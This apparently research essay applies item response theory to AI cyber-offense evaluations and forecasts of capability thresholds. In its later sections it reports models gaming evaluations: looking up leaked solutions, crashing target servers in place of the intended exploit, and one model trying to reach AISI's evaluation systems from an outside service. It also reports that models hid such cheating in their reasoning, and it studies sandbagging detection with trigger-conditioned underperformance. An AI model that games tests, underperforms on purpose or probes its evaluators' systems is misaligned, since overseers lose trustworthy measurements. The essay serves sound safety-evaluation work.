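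The data would have to include the same models in several scaffolds and at several token budgets. SecProbe ran each of its nine models in two scaffolds, which is a start. Published results often can't supply the rest of this data. The study of ten models also surveyed 61 published descriptions of test setups, mostly outside cybersecurity, and 42 gave no token budget.

### Choosing a budget for a threshold forecast

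To forecast when models will cross a threshold, evaluators should measure each model's performance across a range of budgets, then compare all models at the same budget. That budget should depend on the threat. For a threshold about unskilled attackers, it might be a few hundred dollars per target. For a threshold about well-funded groups, it should be as large as the evaluator can afford, and if performance is still rising at that budget, the evaluator should report the result as a lower limit.

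The scale also needs consistent inputs. Evaluators should estimate ability from the average success rate of single attempts, using the same scaffold for every model where possible. Difficulty ratings for threshold-level tasks should apply at the chosen token budget, because a task that looks impossible with 2.5 million tokens may only be hard with 50 million. If older models have results only at the lower budget, evaluators should rerun those still available. Statistical corrections for scaffold and budget are best kept for models that nobody can rerun.

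The forecaster can then repeat the calculation at a second token budget. If raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moves the predicted date from 2029 to 2027, the forecaster should report both dates and the cost of an attempt at each budget.

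## When cyber tasks do not fit a single scale

A common scale can mislead even when every model has the same scaffold and token budget. The usual methods of fitting the scale assume that success depends on one ability, that the result on one task doesn't affect the result on another, and that a task is equally hard for all models of equal ability. They also assume that every model honestly tries to do the task as set. Cyber tests break all four assumptions to some extent.

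### One hacking ability or several

Attacking a web application takes different knowledge from analysing a compiled program, breaking weak cryptography or moving through a company network. A developer could train a model heavily on one of these skills and neglect the others. A single scale works well only if a model's skills improve together.

On general benchmarks, different skills seem to rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation was almost as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. This method looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between scores, and one factor accounted for 75% of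 the variation.

But mixing old and new models raises these correlations. Suppose each model has a web skill and a binary skill (attacking compiled programs). Each skill equals the model's general ability plus a separate deviation with a standard deviation of 100 points.

| Models compared | Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between the two skills |
|---|---|---|
| Several years of models | 400 points | 0.94 |
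| Today's leading models | 60 points | 0.26 |

Web and binary skills are equally distinct in both rows. General progress hides the deviations when the models span several years, but among current models, a high web score is weak evidence of binary skill. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

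In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tried to remove the effect of release date from a leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, using the 96 model configurations scored on all twelve. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. After Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts, the figure fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5, so the sample is too small to show how much of the factor tracks release date.

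Zhu also predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work from the other eleven benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, although the single average did better with tree-based prediction methods. One number therefore captures most of what these benchmarks measure, but probably misses a little.

The variation that a single scale misses may reflect developers' priorities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, weaker pattern in benchmark scores, in which Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well on tasks that require acting in steps and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. A single underlying ability might drive most scores, or developers might be working on many separate skills at once. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation.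 If that explanation is right, a developer that starts investing heavily in exploit development could break the correlation between hacking and other skills, and past correlations would not predict the change.

Benchmark totals also hide differences between tasks by averaging over them. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that results on individual tasks vary along about five times as many dimensions as benchmark totals do.

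Security tasks provide similar evidence. In *CWE-bench*, four agents score within three points of one another overall, but different agents lead on different classes of weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lead three of the ten classes outright. Chance could explain much of this variation, since each class has only 17 to 40 tasks.

The results on individual tasks are harder to explain by chance. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts, and Astra solved 17 that Opus always failed. If the two agents had the same chance of success on each task, we would expect about 16 tasks that only one agent solved, not 50. This estimate assumes that the chances ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, on enough tasks to produce the mixed results that both agents had. The excess could reflect different skills, or differences in what the agents happen to know,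 in their scaffolds, or in how often a safety filter blocked them.

With enough data, analysts can fit a general ability and several specific ones together. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, did this for more than 4,000 language models and six benchmarks, using a bifactor model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b)))

Here θ₀ is the general ability, θₖ is the ability specific to benchmark k, a₀ and aₖ are the task's discriminations for each, and b sets its difficulty. The general factor was strong and stable, but it did not preserve the order of the very top models, which forecasts depend on. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

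Cyber evaluators have a few dozen models, too few for a fit like this. They can instead sort tasks by main skill in advance and estimate a separate ability for each skill, but these estimates are less precise. With 25 tasks per skill and a success rate of 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 69 points, so a gap of less than about 190 points between a model's abilities on two skills could be due to chance.

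Separate abilities matter most when a threshold-level task depends on a skill that is improving unusually fast or slowly. If the overall scale rises by 300 points a year but binary skill rises by 200, a binary task 600 points away will take three years to reach, instead of the two that the overall scale predicts. Formulas that add skills together, like the one above, can also overestimate a model's chance of completing attacks that need several skills, because they let strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. If a model has a 90% chance of getting through the web part of an attack and a 20% chance of getting through the binary part, its chance of completing both is 18%.

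### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Local independence fails most clearly on cyber ranges, where an agent usually can't try a step until it has completed the previous ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones and finished the attack once in ten attempts. If the steps were 32 independent tasks, each with a 53% chance of success (17/32), the chance of completing all of them would be 0.53³², or less than one in 500 million.

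A chain explains the result much better. Suppose the agent has the same chance q of passing each step it reaches, and the attempt ends at the first step it fails. The average number of completed steps is then

q + q² + … + q³² = 17, which gives q ≈ 0.958

The chance of finishing is 0.958³², or about 25%. About 24% of the time, an agent with that chance would finish at most one of ten attempts, so Kimi K3's single finish is unsurprising.

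By the same calculation, GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average, had a 92% chance of passing each step. In NIST's published assessment, the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, which implies a 99.3% chance of passing each step and an 80% chance of finishing. The two most reliable models finished in six and seven of their ten attempts, slightly fewer than the predicted eight, perhaps because some late steps are harder than average.

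Treating the steps as separate tasks also makes the results look too precise. Ten attempts at 32 steps would count as 320 results, and the estimate of Kimi K3's ability would have a standard error of 19 points. The chain model counts only the steps Kimi K3 reaches, about 178 in total. Kimi K3 passes nearly all of them, so each result adds little information about its ability, and the standard error is 65 points.

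Counting steps the agent never reached as failures causes another error. If only one attempt in ten reaches step 30, and that attempt passes it, counting the other nine as failures puts the step 382 points above the agent's ability, even if the step is trivial. Those nine results should be left blank.

A sequential response model does this. It gives each step its own difficulty and applies the usual formula only to steps the agent reached:

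P(pass step k, having reached it) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δₖ)))

A graded response model instead treats the whole attempt as one result with several ordered levels. It gives the chance of reaching at least level k:

P(level k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − δₖ)))

Each level is more difficult than the one before, and the chance of stopping exactly at a level is the difference between two neighbouring curves. The graded model suits tasks like those in ExploitBench, where an evaluator records the highest result reached, while the sequential model suits a cyber range, where each step is a separate obstacle.

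The choice between the two models can change a forecast even when both fit today's results equally well. In this invented example, an attack has three stages and every discrimination parameter is 1.

| | Today | After a gain of 2 logits (347 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches stage 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Reaches stage 2 | 38% | 82% (graded) or 85% (sequential) |
| Reaches stage 3 | 12% | 50% (graded) or 65% (sequential) |

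In the sequential model, higher ability raises the chance of getting past each of the three obstacles, and these improvements multiply. Evaluators can choose between the two models by checking which one better predicts the next generation's results.

Neither model fully captures a range with a token cap. An agent that uses 80 million of its 100 million tokens on the first half of the attack has 20 million left for the second, so its success on later steps depends on how efficiently it completed the earlier ones. Evaluators should record whether an attempt stopped because the agent was stuck or because it ran out of tokens.

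Self-contained tasks can also depend on each other, for example when several use the same vulnerable program. Analysts can detect this by fitting the scale and checking whether models that do unexpectedly well on one task also do unexpectedly well on another. Hardy and colleagues found such pairs among general benchmark questions under every structure they tried, including those with several abilities. The usual fix is to combine closely related tasks into one task with graded results, but the rule for combining the results matters. Krsteski and colleagues showed that requiring every check to pass can result in almost no success even when many individual checks pass.

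### Tasks that become easier only for newer models

A task's difficulty can change even if nobody edits it. Somebody may publish a solution, a new tool may automate the hard part, or a developer may train a model on similar tasks. Stored older models usually gain little from any of these changes.

Many Cybench tasks have solutions online. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by looking up the answer and one in which o3 did. It found none among the nine other models in the comparison. The published solutions made those tasks easier, but only for models able to find and use them.

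Psychometricians say a task shows differential item functioning when two groups of test-takers with equal ability have different chances of success on it. To check a suspect task, analysts estimate each model's ability from the other tasks, then compare how older and newer models of similar ability perform on the suspect one. A consistent gap suggests that the task's difficulty has changed for one group.

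This check is weak with few models. If ten older and ten newer models each attempt a task once, with about a 50% chance of success, the estimated change in difficulty has a standard error of 155 points, so even a 300-point change could be noise. Few older and newer models have similar abilities, which limits how many can be compared.

The check also can't detect a change that affects every task. If leaked solutions make all the anchors 100 points easier for newer models, no anchor stands out, and the change shows up in the fit as 100 points of progress. Evaluators need private tasks to distinguish leaks from progress. *CWE-bench* keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private, and in November 2026 the agents' success rates on the public and private tasks differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points. If later agents do much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, leaks are a likely cause.

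A few leaked anchor tasks distort the link between two suites. Suppose evaluators link last year's suite to this year's through twenty anchor tasks, and leaks have made four of them 400 points easier for newer models. The average gap between the two scales is then wrong by 80 points (4 × 400 / 20). This error raises the ratings of every model and task on the new suite by 80 points, including tasks that never leaked.

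If the best models really gained 300 points over the year, the linked scale shows a gain of 380. A new threshold-level task 600 points above the best model stays 600 points above it, because both shift by the same amount. But the trend is too steep, so the forecast puts the crossing 19 months away instead of 24.

Once evaluators confirm that a task has leaked, they can stop using it as an anchor and give it two difficulties, one for models tested before the leak and one for models tested after. The task still helps to compare models within each group. A repaired task also needs a new difficulty. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes fixes that stopped agents from exploiting loopholes, and success rates fell, so evaluators should not treat the old and new versions as the same anchor.

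Anchor models can also change. An early version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and AISI later reported six of ten for a newer version with the same name. The difference could be due to chance, but anyone who treats the two versions as one model when linking scales has to assume this.

Evaluators can check whether a hosted model has changed by comparing its answers with stored ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with two authors from AISI, retested 16 hosted models on 500 questions each. Matching the answers to earlier records correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Hacking agents give longer and more varied outputs than chat models, so evaluators using this check would need to run an unchanged agent repeatedly to measure how much its outputs vary.

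### Passing by cheating

Passing a task is evidence of ability only if the model did what the task was supposed to test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. It distinguishes two kinds of cheating, in which the model either finds the solution somewhere it should not be available or satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended work.

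CAISI recorded models solving tasks by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench and at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. On CVE-Bench, some models took the target server offline with generic overload attacks instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Several models used the same loopholes on particular tasks, so cheating can make a few tasks look much easier than they are.

Even a low rate of cheating can badly misplace a hard task. Suppose cheating adds 4.8 percentage points to a model's success rate.

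| Honest success rate | Observed success rate | Error in the task's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 25.2% | 30% | 42 points |
| 1% | 5.8% | 314 points |

The second row resembles a threshold-level task that models have only begun to solve. A single false success on such a task can change the forecast, so evaluators should read the transcript of every success. Spot checks are not enough, as CAISI also warns. If 0.3% of attempts contain a successful cheat, a random sample of 100 transcripts has only a 26% chance of including one.

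Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some cyber tasks, and that more capable models did not clearly try more or less often. Asking the models did not reliably reveal cheating, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, the published results contain no successful cheating.

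How analysts treat cheating can matter more than any other choice they make. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last estimates are more than four doublings apart, or over two years of progress if horizons double every six months. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, since the model might have solved the task without cheating. Excluding those attempts removes much of the evidence from the longest tasks.

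In cyber tests, some cheating is itself hacking. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Such an attempt can be evidence of dangerous ability even though it doesn't show whether the model can do the assigned task. Evaluators should record it as a separate outcome, close the loophole and run the task again.

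### Refusing to try

Safety refusals have the opposite effect, making a capable model look weak. If a model would solve 60% of a test's tasks but its provider's filter blocks a fifth of its attempts at random, it scores 48%, which lowers its measured ability by 84 points. Real filters probably block the most dangerous-looking tasks most often, and those likely include the threshold-level ones. Because developers' filters differ, the same task can also look harder for one company's models than for another's.

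A model's tendency to refuse is separate from its hacking skill and may itself have several parts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' scores, while three explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless requests that looked harmful.

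The best way to keep refusals from biasing a model's measured ability is to test a version without safeguards, as CAISI and AISI did with US models in their assessment of Kimi K3. Outside evaluators often lack access to such a version. They can at least count refusals separately from failures, but treating refused tasks as missing data doesn't remove the bias if the safeguards block mostly hard tasks. The model's ability is then estimated from easier tasks, and its results provide little evidence about how it would perform on the hard ones.

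### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Person-fit statistics can detect some forms of it by checking whether a model's pattern of passes and failures is plausible for its estimated ability. In this example, a model has an ability of 0 and attempts four tasks.

| Difficulty −2 | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Chance of this pattern |
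|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | fail | fail | 41% |
| fail | fail | pass | pass | 0.1% |

Both patterns contain two passes, so the one-parameter model estimates the same ability from each. But the second pattern is about 400 times less likely, which is a reason to read the transcripts.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this idea on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. They told models they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. Some models received this instruction for every request, some only for one category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the person-fit test's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of normal models.

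| Where the model changed its behaviour | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|
| One category of harm | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

When a model behaves differently on every request, its answers can look like those of an ordinary model with a different ability. A second test caught 84% of these runs by comparing the model's ability on 40 questions with an earlier estimate. Together, the two tests caught 94–97% of runs in each of the three groups.

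These rates may not carry over to hacking. The models in the study were pretending to be safer than usual, not less skilled, and they were following simple instructions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to underperform might be harder to catch. Odd patterns on cyber tasks can also occur when a model isn't underperforming on purpose. A model can fail easy tasks and pass hard ones because it has strong binary skills and weak web skills, or because a filter blocks some requests. A flag should therefore lead to a review of transcripts rather than an automatic correction of the score.

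The second test also needs an estimate of the same model's ability from an earlier time when it wasn't deliberately failing tasks. Evaluators don't have one for a newly released model. If such a model passed the easy tasks and deliberately failed the hard ones, its passes and failures would match those of a weaker model trying its best. Evaluators would need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as transcripts in which the model found a working approach and then abandoned it, or a hacking ability far below what its programming results would suggest.

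## Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

To use a difficulty scale to forecast when AI will cross a threshold, a forecaster needs to know the ability of today's best models, how fast that ability is rising, and the difficulty of a task at the threshold. The calculation is simple, and most of the work is estimating how wrong each number could be.

### The crossing date

Suppose the best models have ability α today and gain β a month, so that in t months their ability will be α + βt. In the one-parameter model, a model solves a task of difficulty δ with probability p when its ability equals δ + logit p, where logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Setting the two abilities equal gives the crossing date:

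t = (δ + logit p − α) / β

In an invented example, the best model has an ability of 1,000 points, ability rises by 40 points a month, and the threshold-level task has a difficulty of 1,400 points with a standard error of 150. One logit equals 174 points.

| Required success rate | Ability needed | Months from now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,018 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1,400 | 10 |
| 80% | 1,641 | 16 |
| 95% | 1,911 | 23 |

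The error in the difficulty estimate moves every date in the table 150/40 = 3.75 months earlier or later. A 95% interval for the 50% crossing therefore runs from about 3 to 17 months, even if the forecaster knows everything else exactly.

If tasks differ in discrimination, the forecaster divides logit p by the task's discrimination, a. With a discrimination of 0.5, the 80% crossing comes a year after the 50% crossing instead of six months, and with a discrimination of 2, it comes three months after. Nobody can measure the discrimination of a task that no model has solved, so a forecast of reliable success is less certain than a forecast of occasional success.

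The trend line also rises smoothly, while new models arrive every few months. The first model to cross the threshold will therefore usually appear somewhat after the line crosses it, unless that model is a large jump over earlier ones. On the other hand, a trend plotted by release date gives too late a date for a policy that applies during development. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, so anyone forecasting it should subtract the time between a model's first strong test results and its release.

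### Combining the errors

Besides task difficulty, the links between test suites, the newest model's ability and the trend are all uncertain. A different set of equally suitable tasks would also have given a different answer. The invented example continues with a plausible size for each source of error.

| Source of error | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the threshold-level task | 150 points |
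| Links between test suites | 100 points |
| Choice of tasks | 70 points |
| Ability of the best current model | 50 points |
| Trend | 8 points a month |

If the first four errors are independent, their squares add, giving a combined error of 200 points, or five months. The trend error has to stay separate because it grows with time, from 80 points after ten months to 160 after twenty. A simulation accounts for both kinds of error.

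1. Draw a value for each uncertain quantity from its distribution.
2. Calculate the crossing date from those values.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Report the median date and the range that contains the middle 80% of the dates.

In the example, the median is still 10 months, and the 80% range runs from 3.5 to 18 months. The range extends further on the late side because slowing the trend by a given amount delays the crossing more than speeding it up by the same amount advances it. For an 80% success rate, the median is 16 months and the range is 9 to 25 months.

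When one error affects several estimates, the simulation should draw it once per run and apply it to all of them. For example, if the older models took one suite and the newer models took another, overestimating the distance between the suites by 100 points also makes the trend too steep, so the same error should apply to both the link and the trend. The safest method is to resample the original pass/fail results and refit the scale and the trend each time, which carries the shared errors through to the forecast.

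The token budget is different because it reflects a choice of which attacker to consider. Averaging over budgets would produce a date that applies to no specific attacker. If a larger budget adds 200 points, a separate simulation at that budget gives a median of five months until the threshold is crossed and a 16% chance that the best model has already crossed it.

### Fitting the trend

CAISI uses least squares to fit a straight line to the scores of frontier models only on its cyber scale. It defines a frontier model as one more capable than any earlier model from the same country. The line starts with OpenAI's o1, released when leading models began to reason at length before answering.

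Fitting the trend only to frontier models makes sense for a threshold forecast, which concerns the best models. Including cheap or small ones would lower the trend line. Starting at o1 also makes sense, because it leaves out an earlier period when models improved by other means. But a model counts as frontier only if its measured ability beats that of every earlier model, so overestimated models are more likely to be included than underestimated ones. Starting late also leaves few models to fit, and the choice of start date can change the result a great deal. Lyptus Research's doubling time for hacking tasks, for example, was 9.8 months when fitted from 2019 but 5.7 months when fitted from 2024.

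Around its line, CAISI draws a 95% Working–Hotelling band, which shows where the whole line could plausibly lie. If a straight line leaves the band at any point, the data reject that line at the 95% confidence level. The band's half-width at time t is

√(2F) × s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of models, s is their typical scatter around the line, tᵢ are their release dates, t̄ is the average date, and F comes from a standard statistical table. For eight invented frontier models released three months apart with a scatter of 60 points, F is 5.14, and the half-width is 124 points at the newest model's release date and 233 points a year later.

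At 40 points a month, 233 points is about six months of progress. Every line inside the band is straight, so the band doesn't account for a change in pace. If the pace doubled just after the newest model, the best models would be 480 points above the old line a year later, about twice as far as the band allows. The formula assumes that the process that produced the past eight models will also produce the next ones, and past data can't test that assumption.

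A forecaster can use judgement to add a possible change of pace to the simulation. In the invented example, the chance that models cross the threshold within six months is 22%. Adding a one-in-four chance that the pace has just doubled raises this to 32%. The one-in-four figure is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming there is no chance that the pace has doubled.

### Testing forecasts on a general scale

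The best published tests of this approach are by Ho and colleagues, who used the scale that links 38 general benchmarks. They found that frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend gives an ability of around 4.4 units by October 2028.

Ho and colleagues also checked what the method would have predicted in September 2024. They deliberately chose the worst possible moment, just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The line from that date slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Such a small miss is encouraging, but it is only one forecast over one year. A stricter test would also refit the whole scale using only the results that existed in September 2024, since later results can change the estimated abilities of earlier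 models.

When two joined lines are fitted to the historical record instead of one, the best fit puts the bend at April 2024. Before then, ability rose by 0.352 units a year. Since then it has risen by 0.689 units a year, which is 1.95 times as fast. For a task one unit above today's best model, the single line predicts a crossing in 18 to 27 months (95% interval). The pace before the bend gives 34 months, and the pace after it gives 17. The forecast therefore depends more on which period is used to estimate the pace than on the statistical error within that period.

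Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect such a bend. They simulated models whose rate of improvement suddenly rose, generated benchmark scores for them, and fitted the two joined lines to those scores. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two or three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

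The method's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. An alarm is therefore no more than a reason to investigate, which is how Ho and colleagues recommend treating it.

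### Whether the line is straight by convention

The forecasts so far all extend a straight line, but a line that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows fairly steady progress and METR's time horizons show exponential growth, but according to the essay, they are essentially the same graph with different vertical axes.

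Its clearest example uses METR's 50% horizons, which were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, one minor version upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same upgrade is 1.3 doublings.

On an item response scale, the size of each interval depends on the formula that converts ability into a chance of success. This formula is usually a logistic curve, but a curve based on the normal distribution fits most data about equally well. This table shows how far above a model's ability each curve places a task's difficulty, given the model's success rate on the task.

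| Success rate | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 382 points | 379 points |
| 2% | 676 points | 607 points |
| 0.1% | 1,200 points | 914 points |

The essay describes the choice of curve as a fairly minor issue for models, whose index scores correlate at about 0.97 with their simple ranks. That seems right for models and for tasks they solve fairly often. The choice matters more for threshold-level tasks, because their success rates are near zero. If models gain 40 points a month, a task with a 0.1% success rate is 30 months away under one curve and 23 months away under the other.

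The objection weakens a threshold forecast less than it weakens a general claim that AI is "accelerating". Changing the scale moves abilities and difficulties together, so it can't change the date when an ability reaches a given difficulty. It does change which curve looks straight enough to extend. Choosing a scale therefore means assuming that progress will stay steady when measured that way, and forecasters can compare these assumptions by how well they predicted past results.

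Intervals in the one-parameter model also have a concrete meaning, because a gain of 100 points multiplies an AI model's odds of success by 1.78 on every task. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts this, but objects that skill at answering test questions is not the same as capability. Someone forecasting when AI models will succeed at a particular set of exploit tasks can accept that limitation, as long as the tasks represent the threshold well. The one-parameter model also requires all tasks to have the same discrimination, which is a harder condition to meet because real tasks seldom do.

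The essay's most serious point for forecasters is that evaluators design new tests to separate the newest models. By its calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. In a one-parameter fit, that would make a steady gain of 40 points a month look like 60 once models were scored on the newer tests. Ho and colleagues fit a separate slope (its discrimination) for each benchmark, which should correct for the difference, but only if all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape.

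Some or all of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the tests. METR's suite similarly joins very short tasks to longer ones, and its trend bends at about the same place, so the same distortion may affect both trends, rather than one confirming the other. The essay describes its evidence as consistent with this explanation but far from conclusive. A cyber evaluator can check for this problem by seeing whether the acceleration also appears on a set of tasks that has stayed the same since before the acceleration began.

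### How AISI's trend fared

AISI's work on cyber time horizons allows forecasts to be compared with outcomes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI lowered its estimate of the doubling time for these horizons from eight months to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take about 4.9 doublings.

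| Basis of the forecast | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | 39 months | Around the start of 2029 |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 23 months | Around September 2027 |
| What happened | About 7 or 8 months | Spring 2026 |

The last row relies on Mythos Preview's perfect record on AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more, under the same cap of 2.5 million tokens. Six tasks is a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the fitted line, in which case the calculation exaggerates the forecast error. Even so, both forecasts were more than a year too late.

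AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which would have moved the forecast only to between 20 and 25 months. This was a sound test of how firmly the past data supported the trend, but it could not measure the chance that the next models would depart from it. Finding a similar trend in other data doesn't protect against this either. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, close to its own figure, and a forecast based on 4.2 months would also have been far too late.

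The new results also show that release dates are an imperfect guide to when models gain a capability. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. A chart with one point per named model would have missed this improvement.

AISI says that the evidence does not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold", and that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from its trend or the start of a faster one.

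A forecast from a linked scale would also have missed the date, though probably by less. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the scores of models released since early 2025 on its cyber index. The index then combined about fifteen benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five months).

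Extending that line would have predicted a model as capable as Mythos Preview in about November 2026 instead of April. Epoch AI built the index after Mythos Preview appeared, partly from tests such as ExploitBench that also came after it, so this is not a proper test of a forecast. The two misses are also measured differently, one on a fixed set of long tasks and the other on an index of general hacking ability. Still, seven months is a useful minimum for how wrong a short-range cyber forecast can be.

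### Zero Energy

The results on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, were more surprising. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

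If the best models gain 40 points a month, they gain 200 points in the five months it takes to build such a range. If evaluators design a new range to be just beyond today's best model, a model that can solve it may therefore exist before the range is finished. Designers can also use the forecast to decide what ability to aim for.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on the cyber range, which places it at least 219 points above the range's difficulty with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its runs, which places it at least 202 points above. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. If it had ten attempts, it is at least 183 points below the range's difficulty, and the gap between it and GPT-6 Astra is roughly 385 points or more.

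Overall results on Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges suggest a smaller gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, of 216 points if all the challenges are equally hard and somewhat more if their difficulty varies. This gap is consistent with the Zero Energy results if success on Zero Energy rises unusually steeply with ability. With a discrimination of 2, a gap of about 190 points would be enough to produce the same failures and successes.

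A steep rise is plausible because small improvements compound over the steps of a long attack. The chance of completing an attack with forty equally hard steps rises from 5% to 95% over 713 points, compared with 1,023 points for a single task. This explains part of the steepness, and another part may come from a skill that the model either has or lacks. According to Constantin, AISI saw the two newer models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. A jump from 0% to 100% does not by itself show an equally sudden jump in ability.

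The success rate also stopped being informative as soon as the first model solved the range, but time and cost still distinguished the two models that solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. One of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Evaluators who record these figures can keep measuring progress on a range after models saturate it, although completing a range faster doesn't show that a model can complete a harder one.

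Several features of the test affect where the range belongs on a difficulty scale. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results describe what the models can do rather than what ordinary users can get from them. The misconfigured router gave the models a foothold inside the network, so they skipped some of the work of getting in. This made the range easier than designed, and a corrected version would need a new difficulty rating. The comparison between the models still holds if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage. The count for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out unfinished runs, which is harmless if equipment faults stopped them but overstates the success rate if the model got stuck.

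AISI expects to test models from other developers on the range. Those results should help place the range on the difficulty scale, particularly if some model succeeds in a few runs and fails in others. So far, every model tested has succeeded in all of its runs or in none.

### Whether a linked scale would have warned earlier

All recorded attempts at Zero Energy before GPT-6 Astra had failed, so they set no upper limit on its difficulty. Other tests were more informative. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% in network attack simulation and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws on its self-contained challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The two models were almost level in evading detection, at 51% and 52%.

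A forecaster could have learned from these scores that GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the component skills, so its failure on a long attack did not mean that success was years away. To estimate how much harder the whole attack was than its parts, the forecaster would also have needed tasks of intermediate length, such as shorter versions of the same network, on which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded some of the time.

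With such tasks, a forecaster might have placed Zero Energy 400 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, with a standard error of 200. If they also expected the next model to gain about 216 points, they would have given it an 18% chance of solving the range at least half the time. The zero success rate alone gave no basis for an estimate. An 18% chance is high enough to warn a government, but it is far from a prediction that the model would succeed in every run.

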